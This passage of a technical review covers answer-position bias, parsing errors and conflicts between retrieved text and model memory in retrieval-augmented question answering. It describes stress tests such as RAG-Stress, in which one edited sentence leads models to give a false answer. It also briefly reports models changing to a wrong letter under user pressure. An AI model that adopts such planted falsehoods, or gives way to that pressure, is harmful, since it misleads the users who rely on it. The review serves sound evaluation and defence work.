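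The table gives the gap in points. "Direct" means the model answered immediately. In the other columns, it was prompted to think step by step. None of these runs used thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

| Model | English, direct | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
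| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning cut the average gap in English from 8.0 points to about 3.5. It made no difference to GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2's gap grew.

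Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but there are exceptions. When the models answered directly, Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a wider one than DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap also depended on the prompt. Adding five worked examples without reasoning raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points, possibly because some letters were the answer more often than others in those examples. Adding five examples with reasoning raised GPT-5.2's gap from 3.6 to 8.1 points.

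The gaps are mostly wider outside English, and the outliers are hard to predict. Qwen3-32B has a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than 4 in every other language. GPT-5.2's gap is 20.8 points in Chinese but 6.0 in Japanese and Arabic. Li and colleagues don't explain the Chinese result. They scored only whether the letter matched, so the gap could come from a bias toward one letter or from a scoring rule that failed more often on one letter. Either way, a team with Chinese-speaking users would not have found the problem by testing in English.

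Thinking mode appears to remove most of the bias, and Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune. They tested it on DeepSeek-V3.2, where accuracy became more even across positions, and on DeepSeek-V4, where it was already nearly even. DeepSeek-V4 also scored lower in thinking mode, and they suggest this is because it overthinks simple questions. Two models from one developer are weak evidence for a general claim. The study also reports accuracy gaps between positions but not how often individual answers change, so those answers may be less stable than the averages suggest.

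### Moving the useful passage

Another part of the study is closer to retrieval. Li and colleagues gave the model a question with no options and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They placed that document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th, and used 500 questions each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish.

The gap between the best and worst document positions, averaged over the eight models, was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese, and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. The widest gap was 9.8 points, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish, while GPT-5.2's gaps ranged from 1.2 to 2.7. Most models did better with the document at the start or end than in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". In earlier work, moving the document had lowered GPT-3.5's score by more than 20 points.

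Many of the new gaps could be chance. If one answer in ten changed between right and wrong whenever the document moved, but no position had an advantage, the gap between the best and worst of five positions would still average about 2.3 points with 500 questions. Six of the eight models had gaps of 2.1 to 2.8 points in English, so only the two smallest models show much sign of position bias in that language.

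The test is also easier than real retrieval. The other 19 documents were random picks from the same dataset, whereas a search engine returns passages that share the question's keywords and often come close to answering it. Real results may also contradict one another, in which case their order can matter in other ways.

Thinking mode also evened out these results, partly because the model read the documents better. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in thinking mode. The ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and to pick out the most relevant document in 18. The researchers found no clear reason for the improvement on the other 22.

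### Averaging over option orders

The most direct remedy for label bias is to ask the question several times with the options in different orders and average the results. Four options have 24 possible orders, but Zheng and colleagues use only four, rotating the options so that each text appears once under each letter. The system averages the probability of each text across the four orders and chooses the text with the highest average.

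Take the earlier invented question, whose passages support option B. The model gave A a probability of 0.557 and B 0.306. Suppose that it favours the letter A twice as strongly as any other letter and has no other bias. The four rotations then give these probabilities for the two leading texts:

| Text now under letter A | Text first listed as A | Text first listed as B |
|---|---|---|
| The one first listed as A | 0.557 | 0.306 |
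| The one first listed as B | 0.271 | 0.595 |
| The one first listed as C | 0.342 | 0.376 |
| The one first listed as D | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| **Average** | **0.383** | **0.419** |

The supported text wins on average and in three of the four orders. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the system can take a vote over the chosen texts instead.

This requires four calls per question, and in a retrieval system each call includes all the passages. Placing the options after the passages can reduce the computation, because some systems can process the shared start of the prompts once and reuse the result.

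### Dividing out the label prior

Zheng and colleagues also introduced a cheaper method called PriDe. It estimates the label prior, which is the model's preference for each letter regardless of the text beside it, and removes that preference from the answer. The method assumes that the two influences multiply:

p(letter i) ∝ prior(letter i) · belief(text under letter i)

It works in four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and run each one in all four rotations.
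2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every text has been under every letter once, so the texts add the same amount to each letter's average, and any difference between letters comes from the prior.
3. Undo the logarithm and scale the four results to add up to 1. Average these priors over the sampled questions.
4. Run each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

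In the invented question, undoing the logarithm in step 3 gives 0.307 for A and 0.154 for each of the other letters. Scaled to add up to 1, these become priors of about 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. If the whole sample gives the same priors, the correction is:

| Label | Probability | Prior | Probability ÷ prior | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.557 | 0.40 | 1.393 | 0.385 |
| B | 0.306 | 0.20 | 1.530 | 0.424 |
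| C | 0.092 | 0.20 | 0.460 | 0.127 |
| D | 0.046 | 0.20 | 0.230 | 0.064 |

The system now answers B, by a margin of 0.09. A's logit was 0.6 higher than B's, and dividing by the priors reduces that lead by 0.69. If the estimated prior for A had been 0.35, with the rest split equally among the other options, the system would still have answered A.

The result depends on how well PriDe's assumptions hold. PriDe assumes that a model's preference for a letter doesn't depend on the options' order or wording, and that its belief about an option's text doesn't depend on the letter attached to it. Applying one average prior to every question also assumes that the preference is similar across questions. Zheng and colleagues found that priors transferred reasonably well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. But adding five worked examples to the prompt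 changed Llama-30B from avoiding C to favouring it. A prior estimated from questions alone may therefore be wrong for a prompt full of passages, so a retrieval system should estimate it with the passages included.

PriDe's advantage is that it needs fewer model calls. For 1,000 four-option questions, trying every order takes 24,000 calls and rotation takes 4,000. PriDe takes 1,150, with four for each of 50 sampled questions and one for each of the other 950. However, it needs label probabilities, which GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide, so Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers.

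Jeong and colleagues estimate a model's position preferences without test questions, by repeatedly sending it prompts with no meaningful content. Their correction tends to put the right answer in the position where the model's preference is weakest. This makes the benchmark fairer, but it can't fix a system in use, because the right answer isn't known in advance.

### What the remedies change

Ok and colleagues compared remedies on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks without retrieval. Besides PriDe, they tested a two-order method that asks each question in the given order and in reverse, then multiplies each text's two probabilities. These are the average results for benchmarks with at least three options, in percentage points:

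| Remedy | Accuracy gap | Change in accuracy | Change in share wrong in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Two orders | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then two orders | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the two-order method narrow the gap by similar amounts, but PriDe leaves the flip rate almost unchanged, while the two-order method removes about a third of the flips. Reversing the options can't cancel every preference. It swaps the texts at A and D and those at B and C, which cancels a preference that changes steadily from A to D but not a preference for the outer letters (A and D) over the inner ones (B and C).

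The last column shows the main limit of these remedies. With two orders, the share of questions that the models got wrong in every rotation rose by more than accuracy did. In about nine in ten of these newly consistent errors, the model settled on the wrong option it had already chosen most often. Averaging brings out the model's underlying preference, which is wrong if the model has misread the passages.

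### Correct reasoning, wrong option

A model can also work out the right answer and then choose another option. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning of five models separately from their final choices. The test used 300 school maths problems and 300 short stories whose facts the models had to combine. The models didn't retrieve anything, but the stories in the prompts contained the evidence.

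Each question had five options, the last being "Something else". When every option was correct equally often, Llama 3 8B reasoned correctly on 81.0% of the maths problems but chose the correct option on only 66.7%. So on at least 14.3% of the problems, it reasoned correctly but failed to give the right option. The equivalent figure is at least 11.3% for GPT-3.5 and at least 4.2% for GPT-4o. These figures include replies that never named an option.

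The failures were far more common when "Something else" was always the correct option. GPT-3.5 then reasoned correctly on 80.0% of the maths problems but chose the correct option on 16.7%, so on at least 63.3% it reasoned correctly and chose the wrong option. The models often picked the listed number closest to their own result. Changing the wording to "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score to only 32.3%.

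GPT-4o had the opposite problem. On the stories, it correctly chose "Something else" 83.7% of the time but reasoned correctly only 41.8% of the time. A model that reaches a wrong answer that isn't among the options will also choose "Something else", which counts as correct in this test.

*Beg to Differ* measures how often somewhat newer models choose an option that their reasoning doesn't support. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from about 66,000 replies to general-knowledge questions without retrieval, then asked a judging model which option the remaining reasoning supported. Depending on the model, the reasoning failed to support the chosen option in 0.9% to 3.1% of English replies and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean replies. Among wrong answers alone, the ranges were 3.4% to 12.9% in English and 18.0% to 28.1% in Korean.

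Thinking mode reduced Qwen3-32B's overall rate in English from 2.2% to 0.9%. All these rates are rough, because they include reasoning that reached no conclusion and because the judge matched the human verdict in only 62.5% of the 24 cases used to check it. Translating the Korean replies into English before judging them may also have added errors.

Pressure from a user can also lead a model to answer with a different letter from the one its reasoning supports. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which a model's reasoning reached the correct answer but its reply gave another letter. These failures were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong letter. In 84% of these failures, the correct letter still had the highest probability at the point where the answer should begin. A system that scored the labels at that point would have recorded a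 correct answer even though the user saw a wrong one.

Making the final letter match the reasoning lowered overall accuracy in this study. The reasoning can be wrong when the letter is right, as GPT-4o's results on the stories show. Developers can also address mismatches by rewarding agreement between the two during training.

### Replies that the parser misreads

Sometimes the model answers correctly and the program that extracts the letter gets it wrong. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared extraction methods on eight small models answering multiple-choice questions without retrieval. When the models reasoned freely on a corrected version of MMLU, a set of pattern-matching rules found no answer in 8.2% of replies.

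Extracting answers with fixed rules hid the benefit of reasoning. Under these rules, the models scored 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% when they had to answer in a fixed format. When xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, was used instead, the scores were 60.3% and 58.0%.

The effect can be much larger. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied several extraction methods to reasoning models. These are some of the scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, again without retrieval:

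| Extraction method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few exact phrases, such as "The answer is" | 15.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| The last single capital letter | 66.8% | 63.4% | 62.0% |
| A wider range of answer phrases | 68.4% | 65.2% | 64.2% |
| The benchmark software's own rule | 72.1% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Asking the model again | 77.0% | 72.6% | 72.0% |

The method in the last row, which Jo and colleagues call Answer Regeneration, gives the model its original prompt and its own reasoning, followed by "Answer:", so that the model only has to name its choice. This helps when the model ran out of space while reasoning, or discussed several letters before settling on one. In a sample of 300 disagreements on MMLU, human readers agreed with the regenerated answer far more often than with the rule's answer.

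The second call may answer the question afresh instead of just extracting the answer from the reasoning, because its prompt includes the question. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% on MMLU when it finalised its own reasoning, and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B finalised the same reasoning. Some of that improvement must come from Qwen3-8B, so a fair comparison of models needs each one to finalise its own answers.

xFinder has a similar weakness. Molfese and colleagues gave it replies that they had written to contain no single answer. With one such prompt, the larger version still returned a letter 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. It had apparently started answering the questions itself. It also missed nearly all contradictions, flagging only 1.9% of the replies whose final letter contradicted their reasoning.

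A sudden fall to chance level is another reason to inspect the raw replies. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6% in Jeong and colleagues' standard test, 67.1% with the option letters removed and 64.6% with the options shuffled. With both changes it scored 23.8%, about what guessing would give. Jeong and colleagues attribute the fall to the model relying on shortcuts. But neither change alone lowered the score much, so a fault in matching replies to options is at least as plausible.

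A practical safeguard is to let the model reason freely and then end with a fixed line that gives both the letter and the full text of its choice. If the letter and text disagree, the model has failed to match the letter to its option. If they agree but contradict the reasoning, the final choice needs checking against the passages. If all three agree but the recorded letter is different, the parser has extracted the wrong letter.

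## When the retrieved text contradicts what the model remembers

When neither labels nor parsing explains a wrong answer, the cause may be a conflict between the passages and the model's stored knowledge. The model can keep a wrong answer it remembers even though a passage gives the right one, or drop a right answer it remembers because a passage gives a wrong one.

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. Each question came with a document containing the answer, which they altered to make false versions. When GPT-4o had answered correctly without the document, it adopted a false document's answer 60.8% of the time, an error they call context bias. When it had answered wrongly and the document was true, it kept its own answer only 4.1% of the time, an error they call prior bias.

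The models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth. A model is therefore more likely to adopt a dose that is 20% too high than one that is ten times too high.

### Why reducing one error can increase the other

A model that relies less on its passages will be misled less often by false ones, but it will also correct fewer of its own mistakes when the passages are true. Real searches produce both situations. In *ASTUTE RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 1,000 questions, with and without ten Google results. On 19.2% of the questions, exactly one of the two answers was right. The answer without passages was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer with passages in 52.6%, so always siding with either one would be wrong in about half of them.

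To reduce both errors, a system needs some sign of which source is right. Wu and colleagues tried running each question with and without the document and keeping the answer to which the model gave the higher average token probability. Because these probabilities were distributed very differently with and without the document, they also tried comparing each answer's percentile among answers produced the same way.

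| Model and correction | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o, probabilities | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, percentiles | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3, none | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3, probabilities | 55.6% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3, percentiles | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

(The two bias figures for uncorrected GPT-4o are half the 60.8% and 4.1% given earlier, apparently because the table counts each error as a share of both kinds of conflict together.)

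Accuracy rose, so the probabilities help indicate which source is right. But prior bias also rose, and for Llama-3 it became the more common error. Whether the percentile correction is an improvement depends on how often the documents are false. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more false documents than a normal search would return, which favours a correction that relies less on documents.

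### RAG-Stress: one false sentence

The most detailed recent measurement of context bias is *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers took a passage that supported the right answer and edited one assertion so that the passage supported a chosen wrong answer of the same type, called the foil. They tested fifteen systems on three sets of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA). Seven of the systems were large models reached through an API, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were search agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outcomes. The agents couldn't search during the test, so every system worked from fixed passages.

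Zhou and colleagues tested each system with two different instructions. The strict one was to treat the documents as the main source of truth and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one was to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". They also placed the sentence containing the answer at the beginning, middle or end of its passage, without changing the order of the passages. Each passage had an edited and an unedited version, so there were twelve conditions per question.

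The main measure is the misleading rate. Let K be the set of questions that the model answers correctly closed-book. Then

MR = (1 / |K|) · Σ_{q ∈ K} 1[the answer to q matches the foil and not the reference answer]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right closed-book. Given the edited passages, it gives the foil on 80 of those 400 and some other wrong answer on 20. Its misleading rate is 80/400, or 20%. The other 20 errors don't count, because the edit didn't supply those answers, and neither do the 100 questions it missed from the start.

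These are the average misleading rates on TriviaQA:

| Systems | Instruction | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | Soft | 8.6% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| API models | Strict | 20.3% | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| Open models, 7–9B | Soft | 22.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| Open models, 7–9B | Strict | 34.5% | 34.1% | 42.5% |
| Search agents | Soft | 36.9% | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| Search agents | Strict | 47.7% | 44.2% | 52.2% |

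The strict instruction raised the rate for every system at every position. The average increase across all fifteen systems was between 10.9 and 13.5 points, depending on the dataset. In one published case, Llama-3-8B correctly answered a question with *Tomb Raider* without a retrieved passage. Given a passage edited to support *Uncharted*, it still answered *Tomb Raider* under the soft instruction but switched to *Uncharted* under the strict one.

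The direction of this effect is unsurprising, since the strict instruction tells the model to do this. More worryingly, the instruction had almost no benefit on TriviaQA, where each group's average accuracy with unedited passages differed by half a point or less between the two instructions.

The search agents did worst, replacing more than a third of their correct answers with the foil even when the soft instruction allowed them to overrule the passages. Training that rewards reliance on search results could cause this, but the agents differ from the other systems in more than training. Each model was also tested on a different set of questions, those it could answer from memory, so small differences between models' rates mean little.

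Results were similar on medical multiple-choice questions. The test used 1,000 English questions from US licensing exams, with one of the listed wrong options as the foil. The API models averaged a soft rate of 11.1% and a strict rate of 24.0%, while the search agents averaged 40.1% and 49.9%. Rates on 1,000 Chinese questions were within two percentage points of these for both groups.

The evidence on the false sentence's position is weaker. Averaged over all systems, the misleading rate was highest when the false sentence came last and lowest when it came in the middle, on all three datasets. GPT-5.6 didn't follow this pattern on TriviaQA, where its misleading rate under the strict instruction was 19.9% with the false sentence at the end and 20.7% with it in the middle. Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller check with confidence intervals, using 300 questions and two models. Under the strict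 instruction, the models' misleading rates were 10.9 and 9.6 points higher with the false sentence at the end than in the middle, and both intervals excluded zero. The difference between the beginning and the middle could have been due to chance, as could every difference under the soft instruction.

Human annotators checked 1,000 of the edits and passed 88.1% on every criterion, such as whether the edited passage supported the foil. Excluding the edits that failed widened the gap between instructions from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so faulty edits don't explain the gap.

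### More harm without more correction

The strict instruction might still be worth using if it helped models correct wrong memories. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a separate paired audit, giving two small open models the same 500 TriviaQA questions under every condition. They counted harmful replacements when a model saw edited passages for questions it had answered correctly without passages, and corrections when it saw unedited passages for questions it had missed.

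| Model | Measure | Soft | Strict | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Right answer replaced by the foil | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Llama-3-8B | Wrong answer corrected | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | Right answer replaced by the foil | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong answer corrected | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

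The strict instruction clearly increased harmful replacement. The audit showed no clear gain in correction, though its intervals don't rule out a gain of less than two points. So reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. When these models didn't know an answer, they seem to have used the passage under either instruction, and the soft instruction gave some protection against harmful replacement with little or no loss of correction.

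The replacement rates are higher in the audit than in the main test, but the two aren't comparable because the audit used compressed versions of the models and a different selection of questions. The audit also moved whole passages around the prompt, so it didn't test where in a passage the false sentence does the most harm.

The audit also confirmed that the edits caused the foil answers. With unedited passages, the models gave the foil on at most 0.3% of the questions they knew. A control like this matters because adding text can by itself make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested GPT-4o on 74 questions it had answered correctly without retrieved passages. It got 42 wrong when given three false passages per question, and 28 wrong when given three ordinary Wikipedia passages.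 Those Wikipedia passages were picked by keyword search, and some may not have contained the answer. The false content may therefore account for only a third of the 42 errors.

### When the passages win

Studies of these conflicts have reached opposite conclusions about which source models prefer. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped the names in passages and found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written false passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers have been comparing different situations, and proposes three:

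- The model sees a single document and nothing draws attention to its own view. The main influence is then how coherent the document is. A swapped name can clash with the rest of its passage, while a passage written from scratch around the false claim reads smoothly.
- The model has already given its own answer when the contradicting document arrives. The main influence is then how well it knows the fact.
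- The instructions say which source to use, and this overrides the other influences.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 short factual questions, such as who directed a given film. The conflicting document was one confident sentence naming a wrong answer, and the table shows the percentage of replies that followed this false sentence. Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page were used as a proxy for how often the fact appeared in the training data. In the test of a committed answer, the model's own closed-book reply appeared as an earlier turn of the conversation. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the questions, in which the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

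| Model | Document alone, well-known facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

When the prompt instead told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. For the three closed models, changing the instruction moved the rate at which they followed it by 88 to 94 percentage points, more than anything else in the study.

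The committed answer has to be a real turn in the conversation to have this effect. Just telling GPT-5.5 that it had previously given a certain answer left its rate at 98.2%. Most retrieval systems put the question and passages into a single prompt, so their setup resembles the one in the first column, where nearly every model deferred to the document even on facts it should know well. A chat assistant that answers from memory and then searches is closer to the middle columns.

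After committing to an answer, DeepSeek V3 gave neither that answer nor the document's in about a quarter of its replies. Its low rate of following the document therefore overstates how often it kept its own answer.

These rates are far above those in RAG-Stress, where GPT-5.6 adopted the foil about 20% of the time even under the strict instruction. The surrounding text is a likelier explanation than the models' lack of knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's study, the false sentence was the only evidence, whereas RAG-Stress left the rest of the passage unchanged, so it could still point to the true answer. The models in Jeripity Venkata's study answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without retrieved text, but this can't be the main reason for the higher rates, because GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 98% of the time whether or not its closed-book answer was right.

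That would fit the claim about coherence, which Jeripity Venkata supports with earlier studies but didn't test. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) provide some direct evidence. They ran 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. When they replaced the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the false claim, the probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 0.19.

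The other results show that it is hard to predict a model's behaviour from a general rule. Larger models tended to keep their remembered answers more often. 17 of the 31 models also kept them more often for better-known countries, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not. Further training after the initial stage made Qwen3 models rely less on memory, while the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models relied on it more. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points, so a team can't safely assume that a model that follows the documents under one prompt will do so under another.

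### Inside the model

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, which is how text from a retrieved passage reaches the answer. A feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position using fixed weights, and much of the model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in those weights.

According to Jeripity Venkata's review, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) traced unfaithful answers to both attention heads and feed-forward layers. Some attention heads, called copying heads, failed to retain the relevant text while the model wrote its answer. Some feed-forward layers gave stored facts too much influence on the prediction. Interventions on these heads and layers provided evidence that both contribute to unfaithful answers.

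Researchers can measure how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. They convert the model's internal state just before and just after the layer into two sets of probabilities over the vocabulary, then calculate how much the sets differ. A large difference doesn't mean that the change was wrong, because it also occurs when a model correctly recalls a fact.

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found that a model can lose much of its ability to use a passage while keeping its ability to recall facts. They scrambled a small part of Qwen3-8B's internal state in four of its layers, choosing the part with the least direct effect on the next token. On one dataset, the share of conflicts in which the model preferred the passage's answer over the remembered one fell from 88% to 22%. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions from memory fell by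 no more than two points. When they scrambled a different part of the state as a control, the model still preferred the passage's answer in 81% of conflicts, but its accuracy from memory fell by 14 to 17 points. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference for the passage's answer fell from 83% to 65%.

In the damaged model, the remembered answer became more likely, but so did an unrelated name of the same type, by almost the same amount. Weakening a model's use of context therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen its recall.

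Turning down the heads that use context, or those that use memory, may work on one set of conflicts but fail on another. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) identified heads that mainly used one or the other. But Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work by Li and colleagues (2025), who found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The effects of adjusting several heads also didn't simply add up. All this evidence comes from open models whose internal states researchers can inspect.

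### Stating a source policy

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which source to follow, and the right instruction depends on the documents. The model can't have learned a company's own leave policy from training, so the prompt can give the document priority. For pages from the open web, a version of the soft instruction is safer, because it lets the model use the passages where its training covered little and disregard them where they contradict an established fact.

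The instruction to use only stored knowledge produced the lowest rates in Jeripity Venkata's table, but it is a poor policy for a retrieval system because a model that follows it also ignores true passages. The test used only false documents, so it couldn't measure this drawback.

The soft instruction has its own weakness when facts have changed. If a drug's recommended dose changed after the model's training, the model will treat the old dose as well known. The RAG-Stress audit used trivia questions, whose answers rarely change, so its finding that the soft instruction has little downside may not apply to current medical guidance.

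Two paraphrases of each instruction in RAG-Stress produced a similar effect, with gaps between 7.8 and 11.6 points. But wording strongly affected the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, so a team should still test its own prompt. The test needs two sets of questions: ones the model answers correctly closed-book, each paired with a false passage, and ones it answers incorrectly closed-book, each paired with a true passage. With only the first set, a model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score.

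### Context-aware decoding

If the model's logits are available, a system can strengthen the influence of the passages directly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at each token, once with the passages and once without. It then combines the two logits for every possible token:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) · logit with passages − α · logit without passages

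The setting α controls the strength, and α = 0 gives the ordinary answer. Suppose the model remembers one answer and the document gives another.

| | With passages | Without passages | Adjusted, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| Document's answer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.0 |

The passages lowered the remembered answer's score by 1.0 and raised the document's answer's score by 1.0, which wasn't quite enough to change the outcome. The method extends each shift by half, so the document's answer leads by 0.5. With these numbers, any α above 0.25 puts the document's answer ahead.

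On multiple-choice questions, applying the same formula to the option labels won't remove label bias. If the model adds 0.7 to the score for A in both runs, the adjusted score still contains 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7.

Shi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier on NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the right answer in each document with a random name and counts that name as correct. At α = 1, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on the altered documents and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the originals. FLAN-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions, gained far less. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered documents. On the originals, which had been part of its training, it fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

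The main problem with context-aware decoding is that its formula doesn't depend on whether the document is true. NQ-Swap exposes this because it counts repeating a falsehood from the document as a correct answer. The numbers in the table could belong to the question about the 1998 *Psycho*, where the model remembers Gus Van Sant but someone has edited the passage to name another director. Context-aware decoding would then make the model give the false name, when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

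Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that this problem extends to the method's main successors. They write the whole family as

q(y) ∝ p_without(y)^(1−τ) · p_with(y)^τ

where p_without and p_with are the probabilities of a token y without and with the passages. At τ = 0 the model answers from memory, and at τ = 1 it gives its ordinary answer with passages. Values in between blend the two, and context-aware decoding goes beyond them with τ = 1 + α. In the example above, the remembered answer leads by 2.5 − 2τ, so only a τ above 1.25 gives the document's answer. If a false document has already changed the model's answer, the system needs the opposite, a τ low enough to bring the remembered answer back. No fixed value can do both.

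Some successors change the strength at each token. AdaCAD, for example, sets α according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ. This avoids needless changes when they are similar, but a false document that misleads the model can produce as large a difference as a true one that corrects it.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, also chooses a direction, by checking at each token whether the model's top probability is higher with the passages or without them. If it is higher with them, the method amplifies the passages' influence. Otherwise, it blends the passages with the model's memory. They tested the method on models from four families, sorting the questions by whether each model knew the answer. When the model was right and the document wrong, the share of right answers rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33%, with no loss when the document was right.

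Even at the top of that range, a false document still misled the model on two questions in three. The top probability measures how concentrated the model's prediction is, and a clear, confident falsehood can concentrate it as much as the truth can. Wu and colleagues also got higher accuracy on all three models they tried by comparing percentiles instead of raw probabilities, which suggests that comparing raw probabilities isn't the best signal.

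*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) tries to limit the damage when there is no conflict to resolve. It first predicts whether the passages and the model's memory conflict. The model decodes normally unless a conflict is predicted, in which case the method applies the contrast and weakens it as the output becomes more faithful to the passages. This should prevent unnecessary changes, but the method is still meant to increase the passages' influence, so it will also favor a false passage that triggers the conflict prediction.

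### Astute RAG

Astute RAG, which Wang, Wan and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses only prompts and doesn't need access to the model's logits. It has the model write down what it remembers, so that the model can compare that text with the retrieved passages.

1. The model writes a short passage from its own knowledge. The prompt asks for accurate, relevant information and allows the model to write nothing if it has nothing reliable to add.
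2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external. The model sorts them into groups that agree with each other, notes where the groups conflict, and sets aside irrelevant text.
3. The model proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups are, and chooses one answer.

In the default version, a single prompt covers the last two steps. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi. Four of the retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and one seemed to support Zachary Levi. The model assigned 95% confidence to the group supporting Jason Lee and 25% to the group supporting Zachary Levi, and correctly answered Jason Lee.

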